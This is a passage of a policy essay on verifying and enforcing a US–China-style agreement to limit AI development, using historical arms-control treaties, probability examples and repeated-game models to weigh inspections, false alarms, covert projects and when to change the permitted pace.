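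Plan A applies the same reasoning before any theft has occurred. Its parties stay paused until they trust their protections against weight theft. In the scenario, this allows them to resume in January 2030. The AI Futures Project lists as an open question whether anyone could tell so early that theft can be prevented.

A theft would be hard to detect, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The parties could hire teams to attempt a theft, but even repeated failures would leave considerable uncertainty. If 20 equally skilled teams tried independently and all failed, the chance that the next one would succeed could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. A real intelligence agency might also be more skilled than any of these teams.

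B's government could also take models from B's declared data centres without breaking in. The guards there live under B's laws, so the government could order them to let someone copy a model for the covert project. A therefore needs to trust the protections in B's data centres as well as those in its own, which probably means having its own inspectors at B's doors. Until A can trust those protections, it should assume that B's covert project can have any model that B's declared projects have.

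### The battleship limit of 1936

Governments have tried before to specify in a treaty how they would respond to cheating or competition from outside it. The closest match to a responsive rule is in the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, usually called the Second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. Each party also had to send the others the details of every major warship at least four months before starting to build it. Japan, the third-largest naval power, had left the negotiations and did not sign.

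The negotiators dealt with Japan in two ways. For guns, they agreed that the limit would rise automatically from 14 inches to 16 if any party to the 1922 naval treaty had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the limit rose. For tonnage, they wrote an "escalator clause", Article 25. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, any party could exceed them as far as its national security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. The parties would then consult to keep the departures to a minimum, and after three months each was free to depart, subject to whatever they had agreed.

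The test came in February 1938, when the three governments asked Japan for assurances. They cited "persistent and cumulative reports" of very large Japanese battleships, according to a chronology on ibiblio. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament that Japan had refused on 12 February (Hansard, 1938). The British then asked the Americans to hold back until they had talked, according to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* (Johnson, 1938).

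Hull (1938) privately admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that the United States had no "completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limit, and he saw this as a serious objection to using Article 25. He based his case on Japan's refusal, which he thought affected American security. The Waikato Times' *NAVY STRENGTH* (1938) reported that Britain went further in its public note, stating that it had no alternative but to treat the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them. Japan's explanation that a weaker navy needs secrecy was plausible, but it would have applied whether or not Japan was building giant ships.

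After the three months of consultation, the parties raised the limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June. Britain had wanted a lower limit, and Hull had wanted none. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that 45,000 was the lowest number they could agree on (Hansard). Britain promised to stay at 40,000 for the time being and hoped that other European navies would too. Germany accepted the new limit the same day, and Italy joined in December, according to the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

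So the mechanism preserved a limit, but one 29% higher than the original. That seems better than the likely alternative, in which each navy would have chosen its own figure. The new limit did nothing to restrain Japan. Japanese naval circles warned in April that they would have to build bigger ships if the others did, but Japan had begun the *Yamato* the previous November. She came to about 64,000 tons, so the suspicion was correct, but the new limit was still far too low to allow a ship that could match her. War in Europe ended the system 14 months after the protocol.

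Cheating by a member also went undetected under the treaties. Germany had accepted the 35,000-ton limit in a linked agreement with Britain and declared the *Bismarck*, under construction since 1936, at that size. The ship actually displaced more than 41,000 tons. This case is the more worrying one for an AI agreement, because everyone was watching the country that had openly refused to sign, while the exchange of information gave them false comfort about a country that had signed.

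A higher battleship limit was expensive, but larger ships did not endanger the countries that built them, whereas AI systems built under a higher capability ceiling might. Faster work in British shipyards also didn't improve Japan's ships, but declared AI projects help covert ones through leakage. And a navy that was behind in 1938 could hope to catch up by 1942, while a state that falls behind in an intelligence explosion may not have four years to recover.

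### Staying ready to test after 1963

In the 1963 test ban treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but could continue testing underground. The treaty had no adjustable limit. The United States prepared for possible cheating by staying ready to resume the banned tests.

The United States had learned this from experience. Both superpowers had observed an informal moratorium on nuclear testing since 1958. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union abandoned it and began a series of dozens of explosions that it had clearly been preparing for months. The Americans had let their preparations lapse and needed almost eight months to begin a large series of atmospheric tests.

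When the treaty reached the Senate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards, and President Kennedy accepted them. The United States would continue a vigorous programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories strong, maintain the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations. It kept Johnston Atoll in the Pacific available for atmospheric tests until Congress stopped the funding in 1993.

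The limits held, and none of the three original parties ever tested in the atmosphere again. It's less clear how much the safeguards contributed, since fallout was unpopular and underground tests met most military needs. Their surest effect was to help persuade a sceptical Senate to approve the treaty by 80 votes to 19. But they included a promise of vigorous underground testing, which helped the arms race continue, and the United States carried out hundreds more tests before it stopped in 1992.

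An AI agreement could copy the idea, but readiness would be more dangerous. An idle test site in the Pacific threatens nobody, whereas Davidson fears that a reserve of idle chips and finished training plans would fuel an intelligence explosion if the deal broke down. B would also find it hard to tell whether A was staying ready or preparing to cheat. Detection was easier in 1963 too, because an atmospheric nuclear test spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, and a training run leaves no such debris.

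It still seems worthwhile for the declared projects to keep the safety case for the next stage up to date, which they could do without training the next model. If the parties later had good reason to raise the ceiling, they might then need months instead of two years to do it, and they would have learned more about safety in the meantime.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran based its limits on how much time they would need to respond to a breakout. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb if it abandoned its commitments. American officials put Iran's at two to three months before the deal and wanted at least a year, which they thought would be enough time to detect a breakout and react. To lengthen Iran's breakout time, the deal cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,060,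 the enrichment level to 3.67%, and the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms.

This is another form of the minimum margin from the previous section. The negotiators chose a number of years and calculated what they could allow the other side to have.

The deal also included a mechanism, known as snapback, for restoring sanctions. A participant that believed Iran was seriously in breach could complain, and if several weeks of talks didn't settle the matter, it could go to the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

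The limits worked while all the parties took part, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to them. In May 2018 the United States left and restored its own sanctions, although the inspectors had found no breach. The agreement's designers had prepared carefully for Iranian cheating but had little protection against an American withdrawal. Iran stayed within the limits for another year before exceeding them in announced stages. By early 2023 a senior American defence official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, after Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The UN sanctions returned in September, but this did not restore the limits.

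Breakout time is harder to use for AI because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need, and the amount would fall as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If a permitted stock of chips gave a breakout time of a year today, it would give four months next year and about six weeks the year after. To keep breakout time at a year, the parties would have to cut the stock by two-thirds annually or stop algorithms from improving. Iran's centrifuges also improved, but inspectors could count and test them.

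Sanctions are also a weaker threat when the suspects are the world's two largest economies. Six powers could impose heavy economic losses on Iran while losing fairly little themselves, but neither the United States nor China could do that to the other.

### Consultation and withdrawal in MIRI's draft

Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. A technical body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions. When the parties disagree, the draft's response mechanisms look quite different from those in the older agreements.

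| Mechanism | What sets it off | Delay | If the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, escalator clause | An outsider exceeds the limits | Three months of consultation | Each party may exceed the limits |
| Test ban, withdrawal | A party decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | Three months' notice | The party leaves anyway |
| Iran deal, snapback | A complaint of serious breach | Several weeks of talks, then 30 days | UN sanctions return |
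| MIRI draft, challenge inspection | Credible information about dangerous AI work | Access within 24 hours of approval | No inspection |
| MIRI draft, emergency change of limits | Waiting would be a security risk | None | The change lapses after 30 days |

Inspections are fast and thorough once they start, and officials may watch the site during the 24 hours and search people and vehicles leaving it. But the Council must first approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI agreement should probably use the same default, so that a suspected state couldn't veto its own inspection. That wouldn't guarantee much, since no state requested a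 challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century.

The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country. In an earlier example, a detection method wrongly flagged 50 of 1,000 large data centres. Inspecting all 50 would take two and a half years, so A would have to settle most alarms through consultation or observation.

The emergency rule has a better default. The head of the technical body can change the limits on training immediately, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This works well for a pause. If someone may have stolen a model, the parties can stop training the same day, and a false alarm delays them by a month. But the rule is poorly suited to raising the limits, because a model trained in those 30 days would still exist after the permission lapsed. A and B could use the emergency rule to tighten the limits and require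 consultation before loosening them.

MIRI's draft provides for inspections and sanctions against a covert project and, if those fail, action to disrupt it. It has no equivalent of the escalator clause, so suspicion of one project does not permit others to advance. The authors recognise that leaders might one day have to weigh a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, and they leave that choice to the leaders.

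Leaving MIRI's agreement would also be much more serious than leaving the test ban, which let a party withdraw and test again. A state outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members could stop renting it chips. The authors think an outsider building even one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear exchange, and they want members to respond accordingly. They also worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry, and then withdraw. The Council could therefore cap chip production, and it would consider the risk of withdrawal before approving sales of chipmaking equipment.

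These measures would probably deter a small country. They would deter the United States or China much less, since each has a large stock of chips and the other members could hardly enforce the rules without that country's cooperation. The authors accept that allowing existing chips to remain in use shortens the breakout time, because they decided that the benefits of today's AI were worth it. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and chip factories.

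### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose A and B both let their declared projects advance at 0.2 units a year, and A thinks there is a 10% chance that B has a covert project. A's satellites then flag a large warehouse in B with far more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs. Based on what it knows about the accuracy of its satellite monitoring, A raises its estimate to 57%.

A puts the site under constant observation and asks B privately what it is. B says the building stores frozen food. This would explain the cooling, but B would say the same if it were hiding a data centre. Meanwhile both sides delay publishing new algorithms. They also halt training while security staff check the declared data centres, because a covert project on this scale might have started with a stolen model.

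A doesn't ask for a higher ceiling. An inspection could show within days whether the project exists, while the safety case for another stage would take far longer. Even if the project exists, A doesn't yet know whether a change of pace would help.

A then asks to inspect the warehouse. If B refused, A would face the question that the naval powers faced in 1938. Suppose B would refuse 80% of the time if it had a covert project. If it would refuse 20% of the time when innocent, a refusal raises the probability that it has a covert project from 57% to 84%. If B is secretive about everything and would refuse half the time when innocent, the probability rises only to 68%. A refusal is therefore strong evidence only against a government that normally lets inspectors in, which is a good reason for the parties to make inspections routine before there is any alarm.

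B agrees, and the inspectors find frozen food. Suppose they had a 90% chance of finding a project if the alarm was genuine. Out of 105 alarms like this one, 60 are genuine, and the inspectors would find the project in 54 of those. They would find nothing in the other six or in the 45 false alarms, so the probability that B has a covert project is now 6 out of 51, or about 12%. This assumes that a project that set off the alarm would be in the building A's satellites flagged.

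The result would be much less reassuring if B had been able to delay the inspection. If a few weeks' warning let B move enough equipment to lower the inspectors' chance of success to 50%, finding nothing would leave the probability at 40%. The Iran deal let Iran delay inspectors' access to a suspicious undeclared site for up to 24 days. That may be acceptable for uranium, which leaves traces that are very hard to clean up, but computer chips leave no such traces in a room after they are removed.

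At 12%, A's estimate is almost back where it started, so A has nearly the same reasons as before for choosing a pace. The security check finds no sign of theft. The parties lift the halt, release the research they held back, and return to 0.2 units a year. If the episode lasted six weeks, the declared projects lost about 0.02 units of progress. A should also add the warehouse to its records, so that satellite images of it don't cause the same alarm next year.

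## Keeping the agreement stable when the pace depends on suspicion

The false alarm over B's frozen-food warehouse did little damage because B let the inspectors in and A did not speed up its own projects. Governments won't always be so restrained. Once A and B know that suspicion can change the permitted pace, each has to consider how the other will interpret its precautions, and each may find it useful to claim that it suspects the other. Tying the pace to suspicion can make cheating less attractive, but it can also cause an agreement to collapse even though nobody has broken it.

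### What it takes to deter cheating

A repeated game with illustrative numbers shows how deterrence could work. Suppose complying with the agreement is worth 3 points a year to B, undetected cheating is worth 5, and racing openly against A is worth 1. B values next year 0.9 times as much as this year. If A discovers a covert project, the agreement ends and both countries race from the following year onwards.

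If B always complies, it gets 3 points every year, with each year's points counting for 10% less than the previous year's. The total is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. A permanent race is worth 10 by the same calculation.

Let q be the detection rate and V the value of cheating. B gets 5 points this year. Next year there is a probability q that it is in a race worth 10, and a probability 1 − q that it is still cheating:

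V = 5 + 0.9[10q + (1 − q)V]

Solving for V gives

V = (5 + 9q) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9q)

Compliance is worth 30 to B. Cheating is worth 50 if there is no chance of detection, and about 21 if the detection rate, q, is 30%. The two are worth the same when q is 11%, so any higher detection rate deters B.

A responsive rule makes deterrence easier by reducing what B gains from cheating. If A's suspicions lead the declared projects to speed up, B's covert project gains less ground on them. If this cuts the value of undetected cheating from 5 points a year to 4, for example, a detection rate of 5.6% is enough to deter B. The prospect of a faster pace can reduce B's incentive to cheat even if A never finds the project, as long as B expects A to become suspicious enough to justify speeding up.

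These low thresholds depend on cheating being only moderately attractive and on B caring about the future. If undetected cheating were worth 10 points a year, A would need a detection rate of 39%. If it were worth 5 but B's leaders valued next year only 0.7 times as much as this year, perhaps because they expected to lose office, A would need a rate of 43%.

In the comments under *Additional research for Plan A*, a team member warned that covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began deep into an intelligence explosion. In the game, such a late start would raise the value of cheating. But Kokotajlo believes a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the declared ones, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If he is right, cheating may be worth less than 5 even without a responsive rule.

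The rule can also lose its benefit if weak suspicions make the parties speed up too often. If this reduced the value of compliance to 2.5 points a year, deterring B would again require a detection rate of 11%, even with the value of cheating still at 4.

### What false alarms cost

So far, A has never wrongly accused B. Suppose instead that A has a 5% chance each year of raising a false alarm against a compliant B, and that every alarm leads to a permanent race. The value of compliance, C, is then

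C = 3 + 0.9[0.05 × 10 + 0.95C]

which comes to 23.8 instead of 30. Compliance loses a fifth of its value although nobody cheats. B also has less to lose by cheating, so the detection rate needed to deter it rises from 11% to 21%.

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this kind of problem in a 1984 paper on cartels. In their model, firms agree to limit production to keep prices high, but each firm sees only the market price and not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm cheats, but also when demand is weak. Green and Porter showed that the firms can sustain the cartel if a low enough price triggers a price war of fixed length, after which they cooperate again. In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war responds to a false alarm. The firms still have to fight these wars, because a firm that expected forgiveness would start cheating. But if a war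 lasts longer than deterrence requires, the extra time only costs them money.

The table shows this idea applied to the game, with the same 5% chance of a false alarm. After each alarm, true or false, the parties race for a fixed time and then return to the agreement.

| Length of race | Value of compliance | Detection rate needed if cheating pays 5 | Detection rate needed if cheating pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
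| 1 year | 29.1 | No rate is enough | 63% |
| 3 years | 27.8 | 51% | 28% |
| 5 years | 26.9 | 37% | 21% |
| 10 years | 25.5 | 27% | 16% |
| Permanent | 23.8 | 21% | 13% |

At a detection rate of 30%, the race has to last about eight years to deter B if B gains 5 from cheating, but only three years if B gains 4. A responsive rule that reduces the gain from cheating therefore lets the parties end the race sooner.

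An AI race is much harder to reverse than a price war. In the example of states A and B, the declared projects reach the dangerous level after five years at the old pace, so an eight-year race would take them past it and a three-year race would take them most of the way there.

The parties should therefore look for a punishment other than racing. In the game, any penalty that takes 2 points a year from a party deters it just as well. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes economic sanctions first, then cyberattacks on the forbidden project, then seizing or disabling its hardware. Sanctions could at least be lifted if B turned out to be innocent. But they would hurt B more than A, so A would have less reason to be careful about accusing B.

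### Inspections that reveal too much

More inspections would make deterrence easier, but states often refuse them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspections have to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but the same information can help a rival attack it. If no inspection can show compliance without making the state easier to attack, both states keep arming, even though they would both be better off with a deal. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where American intelligence used UN inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. This gave him a reason to obstruct inspectors even at sites where he had nothing to hide.

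Inspectors in B's data centres could learn where its chips are, how B protects them, and perhaps what its military uses them for. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman rejects the idea that monitoring technology could make trust unnecessary. Each government would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the other side's first declaration of its chips, and its promise not to use inspections for spying.

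In the game, this kind of exposure makes compliance less valuable. The table shows three illustrative levels of inspection. In all three, undetected cheating yields 2 points a year more than compliance, and there are no false alarms.

| Inspections | Yearly value of compliance | Detection rate achieved | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3 | 8% | 11% |
| Moderate | 2.7 | 20% | 13% |
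| Intrusive | 1.5 | 40% | 44% |

Only the moderate inspections deter cheating. The intrusive ones find far more covert projects, but they make the agreement so unpleasant that B loses little if it ends.

Knowing how far a rival has got can be dangerous even if the information has no military use. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. "Enmity", e, measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

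Each team reduces its precautions until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra danger. If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose a safety level of μ ÷ (en), where e is the enmity between teams, or full safety if that is above 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second-place team divided by the enmity. A close race is therefore very dangerous. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.1 results in a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

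The formulas give these overall risks of disaster for two teams with a maximum capability of 1.5.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Most of the added danger comes from a team learning its own capability, which limits on inspections would not prevent. At high enmity, learning the rival's capability adds only two percentage points to the risk here, though it adds about eight if the maximum capability is 2. At lower enmity, knowing the rival's capability makes the race slightly safer, an exception Armstrong and colleagues note. Halving the enmity reduces the risk much more than hiding the rival's progress does.

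The model also leaves out any agreement. As long as A and B kept to a joint safety cap, neither could give up precautions for speed. The result is more relevant to what would happen if the agreement broke down, when each government would know exactly how close the other was. Plan A's open research would help keep them close, and leaders in the model take the greatest risks when the gap is small. That is an argument for inspections that confirm compliance without reporting progress, like the one-bit signal under algorithmic security, although the public would then see none of the safety research.

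### How a precaution can start a race

Suppose A and B are both innocent, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has a covert project. A gets nervous and stops publishing some of its research. B thinks a government with a covert project would do this 60% of the time and an innocent one 20% of the time, so its estimate rises to 25%. B responds by withholding some of its own research, and A's estimate also rises to 25%. After two more exchanges like this, each government is 75% sure that the other is cheating.

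They mistakenly treat every new restriction as independent evidence. B knows that its own secrecy has alarmed A, so even an innocent A would probably react. If a guilty A would react 60% of the time and an innocent one 55%, A's second restriction should raise B's estimate that A is guilty only from 25% to 27%. But officials who have to brief a president the same day may not make this correction, especially if they don't know how their own side's behaviour looks from abroad.

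The consequences are worse if the parties respond to suspicion by speeding up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too, so a government that speeds up as a precaution may create the threat it feared. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that if one state made a dash for superintelligence, others would probably try to sabotage it. But if they had their own chips and weren't sure that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and join the race. They could do the same if they wrongly believed that a dash was under way.

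There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. They set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. The data did not support their predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum was higher and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

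The opponent's behavior did seem to matter. When Fernández Domingos and Han explored the data further, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing it were roughly 80% higher. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and statistically significant in only some versions.

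These findings need replication, because the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed. The 338 players were also individuals in a short game, whereas governments have advisers and months to think. But the players could see what their opponents had done. A and B would be reacting to guesses, so they could start a spiral even if neither did anything unsafe.

Some people would also want the suspicions to be true. A company that would profit from a higher capability ceiling, or an intelligence agency that wants a larger budget, has a reason to present weak evidence as strong. Political beliefs can have the same effect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up, and an American official who believes this may see cheating in almost any evidence. If A can raise its own pace just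 by announcing that it suspects B, it will also be tempted to announce suspicions it doesn't have. B would soon stop taking A's accusations seriously, including the correct ones.

Honest governments can still disagree about what the evidence means. In Plan A's scenario, American regulators want to ban a new method for AI systems that learn on the job, while Chinese regulators think it is fine. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". He points out that radar can detect a missile launch and both sides know it, whereas evidence of dangerous AI would come from experts who often disagree.

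One author replied that he and his coauthors had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks that open research and the ability to destroy each other's chips would improve on today's situation even without a formal procedure. He may be right, but a responsive rule also requires A and B to agree beforehand on what counts as evidence of a covert project. Otherwise, they will have to negotiate it during a crisis, when each already knows which answer it wants.

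### How likely is a breakdown?

Plan A presents the agreement itself as more fragile than its protection against covert projects. It puts the risk of a breakdown or serious decay over ten years at about 50%, which Friedman reports more exactly as 48%. One author puts the risk from covert projects over the same period at about 20%. If the risks are constant, the 50% and 20% estimates amount to 6.7% and 2.2% a year. They shouldn't simply be added, because discovering a covert project could itself cause the breakdown.

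If any false alarm ended the agreement, the 40% chance of at least one in a decade could account for most of the risk of a breakdown.

Expecting the agreement to break down also makes a breakdown more likely. Suppose B thinks the agreement has a 6.7% chance each year of ending for reasons unrelated to cheating. If there are no false alarms, the detection rate needed to deter B from cheating then rises from 11% to 19%, because B has less to lose by risking an agreement that may not last anyway.

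One proposal is to make a breakdown less harmful. Each country would keep an agreed reserve of chips, roughly in proportion to the balance of power before the deal, and would use it if the other data centres were destroyed. If this made life after a breakdown worth 2 points a year instead of 1, compliance would be worth 26.9 instead of 23.8 in the game with a 5% false-alarm rate and a permanent breakdown. But the detection rate needed to deter cheating would rise from 21% to 37%, because B would also have less to fear if caught.

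### Safeguards against a spiral

A common capability ceiling removes much of the reward for exaggerating suspicions. If A's accusation raises the limit for both countries, A gains no lead over B's declared projects. The common ceiling also keeps either side from falling behind, which may be one reason people take risks. But, as Friedman argues, Washington would probably reject a deal that let China catch up.

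Advance notice helps because a state's precautions then reveal less about its intentions. If A has promised to delay publishing research after any alarm of a certain strength, B learns little about A's plans when it delays. The naval powers used notice in this way before they built larger battleships in 1938. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants a 12-month withdrawal period, during which a departing state would have to help neutralise its own AI chip clusters. This would remove the advantage of leaving suddenly, but a government that was leaving in order to race would be unlikely to cooperate. But notice before an inspection is harmful, because it gives a guilty party time to move its chips.

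The case for small steps is that the parties can correct mistakes before much has happened. Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that governments can reverse, and Scher and colleagues propose building up to their full agreement in stages. Small steps help less when raising the pace, because it matters more that each reaction is smaller than the last than that the first step is small. Suppose A and B advance at 0.2 units a year and agree to a rise of 0.05, which alarms one of them, so it asks for another. If each new rise is 80% as large as the previous one, the rises add up to at most 0.25. If each is 10% larger than the previous one, ten rises take the parties back to the old pace of one unit a year.

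An AI agreement should put expiry dates on its exceptions, such as a temporary rise in the capability ceiling, and leave the basic limits in force until the parties decide to change them. When an exception expires, the parties return to the stricter limit unless they agree to extend it. If the agreement itself expires, they have no limit at all, as happened when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026), the two countries could now increase their deployed strategic weapons for the first time in more than 35 years.

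Shared evidence would let A and B argue about the same facts, but earlier treaties had forums for such arguments, with mixed results. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, set up a commission to handle complaints. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* judges that this body was ultimately ineffective at dealing with suspected violations. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

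A dispute over the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, ended better. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government claimed for years that it was for tracking satellites, but admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* counts this as a case in which the Soviet Union cheated and then returned to compliance. The radar was huge and anyone with a satellite could examine it, whereas the range of a missile is hard to judge from a photograph. Soviet politics had also changed by 1989. A covert data centre under a mountain would, like the missile's range, be hard to assess by satellite.

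The scenario in *Plan A by AI 2040* eventually relies on lie detectors for people. According to a passage it quotes, these make agreements more stable because anyone who cheats needs an excuse for refusing to prove their innocence. A refusal would then be much stronger evidence of cheating than it is today. Until the devices exist and both governments trust them, the parties will have to rely on routine inspections for such evidence.

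### Would fear of AI stop governments from cheating?

The repeated game assumes that B would like to cheat if it could get away with it. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about this. One, who would prefer to dismantle the AI chip industry, thinks that governments willing to go that far would be too afraid of AI to attempt a covert project. He also guesses that there is a better than 70% chance that spies would expose one, and that other countries would then very likely bomb it. A 70% chance of exposure over ten years is about 11% a year, almost exactly the detection rate needed in the basic game. Bombing would also be a much harsher punishment than a race, so a lower rate might be enough.

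Another participant answered that fear affects where governments set the limit, but not whether they want to break it. Each country can gain power over the other by building AI that is somewhat more capable than would be best for both. If they become more afraid, they will agree on a lower limit, and each will then be tempted to exceed that one. The reply was that countries sometimes keep their promises out of honour, even when they would gain by breaking them. The critic accepted this but thought it was a different argument, because the agreement would then depend on honour rather than fear.

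An example shows when each of them is right. Suppose the next step beyond the ceiling would give B an advantage worth 10 points and cost A 10 points, and a catastrophe would cost each country 100. If the step carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, B expects to gain 10 and lose 5, so it has a motive to cheat even though the two countries together expect to lose 10. If the risk is 15%, B expects to lose more than it gains, so it doesn't take the step.

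Fear should therefore deter a secret dash to superintelligence fairly well, but it should be much less effective at deterring small breaches of the limit. Cautious governments would probably set the limit well below the most dangerous steps, so exceeding it slightly would still look safe. A government that had done this once without harm might do it again.

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether there is a motive to cheat. It denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and argues that countries overestimate the benefits of winning. If B's leaders accepted this, undetected cheating would be worth less to them than compliance, and they would comply without inspections. But A would have to know that they believed it. The problem becomes harder if both governments have an algorithm that could run a superintelligence on hidden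 chips. As another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion pointed out, each would then have to refuse to use it while knowing that the other could be using it in secret. This requires much more conviction than signing the agreement did.

Friedman doubts that shared fear would do much to keep an agreement stable. Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer less capable AI that they controlled to an agreement that exposed their research and limited their military. Governments can also change their minds, or lose power to people who never shared the fear. A's inspectors can count the chips in B's data centres but can't measure its leaders' fear, so A should keep inspecting even when B seems to have no wish to cheat.

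## When a change of pace is the wrong response

A and B could respond to a suspected covert project by stopping their own projects altogether, getting rid of most of the world's AI chips, or arranging to destroy whatever a cheater builds. Each of these ideas has serious supporters, who think that adjusting the pace of A and B's projects is either unnecessary or too dangerous.

### A halt with enforcement

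Scher and colleagues propose halting development of more capable AI until people know how to make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades. Their agreement bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ban starts well below today's frontier, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using existing models on monitored chips. The parties could change the thresholds, and might have to lower them as better algorithms reduce the calculations needed for a given capability.

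The paper rejects scaling as a hedge against covert projects on the grounds that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that this includes regulators and any international body that might supervise the work. If that is right, A brings the disaster closer by scaling to stay ahead of B. A researcher at MIRI says he would probably prefer further development to a halt if international authorities could oversee it safely. He thinks supervised scaling would be less dangerous than today's race but would still carry an unacceptable risk of losing control, so he would rely on detection and enforcement instead.

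A halt would also cut the covert project off from new research. Suppose a project with 500,000 H100e starts one unit of progress short of superintelligence. Its own research adds 0.016 to 0.07 units a year, so it needs 14 to 62 years. It has about a 20% chance of staying hidden for 14 years if the detection rate is 11% a year, and less than a 1% chance if the rate is 30%. If the declared projects instead advanced by half a unit a year and published their research, leaks would help the covert project reach superintelligence in four or five years, and the declared projects would reach it in two.

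The thresholds don't constrain chips that inspectors haven't found. An H100 typically performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would pass the limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about seven hours. In a year they could perform more than 1,000 times that limit.

Research is harder to stop than training. The MIRI researcher cites early evidence that about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so limits on chips would prevent only about a third of such work. He suggests that inspectors check the code of every monitored run above 10²² calculations against a list of approved techniques. That would stop researchers from secretly testing new methods at scale on declared chips, but a covert project could still test them on its own chips.

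Critics also worry that ten years into a halt, nobody would know what a covert project could have achieved. One proposed remedy is a closely supervised "shadow" project, which would use only as many chips as a covert project might have and show how far such a project could get. To the MIRI researcher, this sometimes seems like chasing "a ghost off of a cliff" and at other times like ordinary security testing. A shadow project might be worth running if it had to stop well before it could automate AI research. Without that limit, it would eventually build the system the halt was meant to prevent, and someone might steal it.

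In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo replies that Plan A, unlike a shutdown, lets the parties adjust the speed of the declared projects to stay ahead of a possible covert one. He would still keep that speed fairly low, because the covert project would probably be stealing much of its progress from the declared ones.

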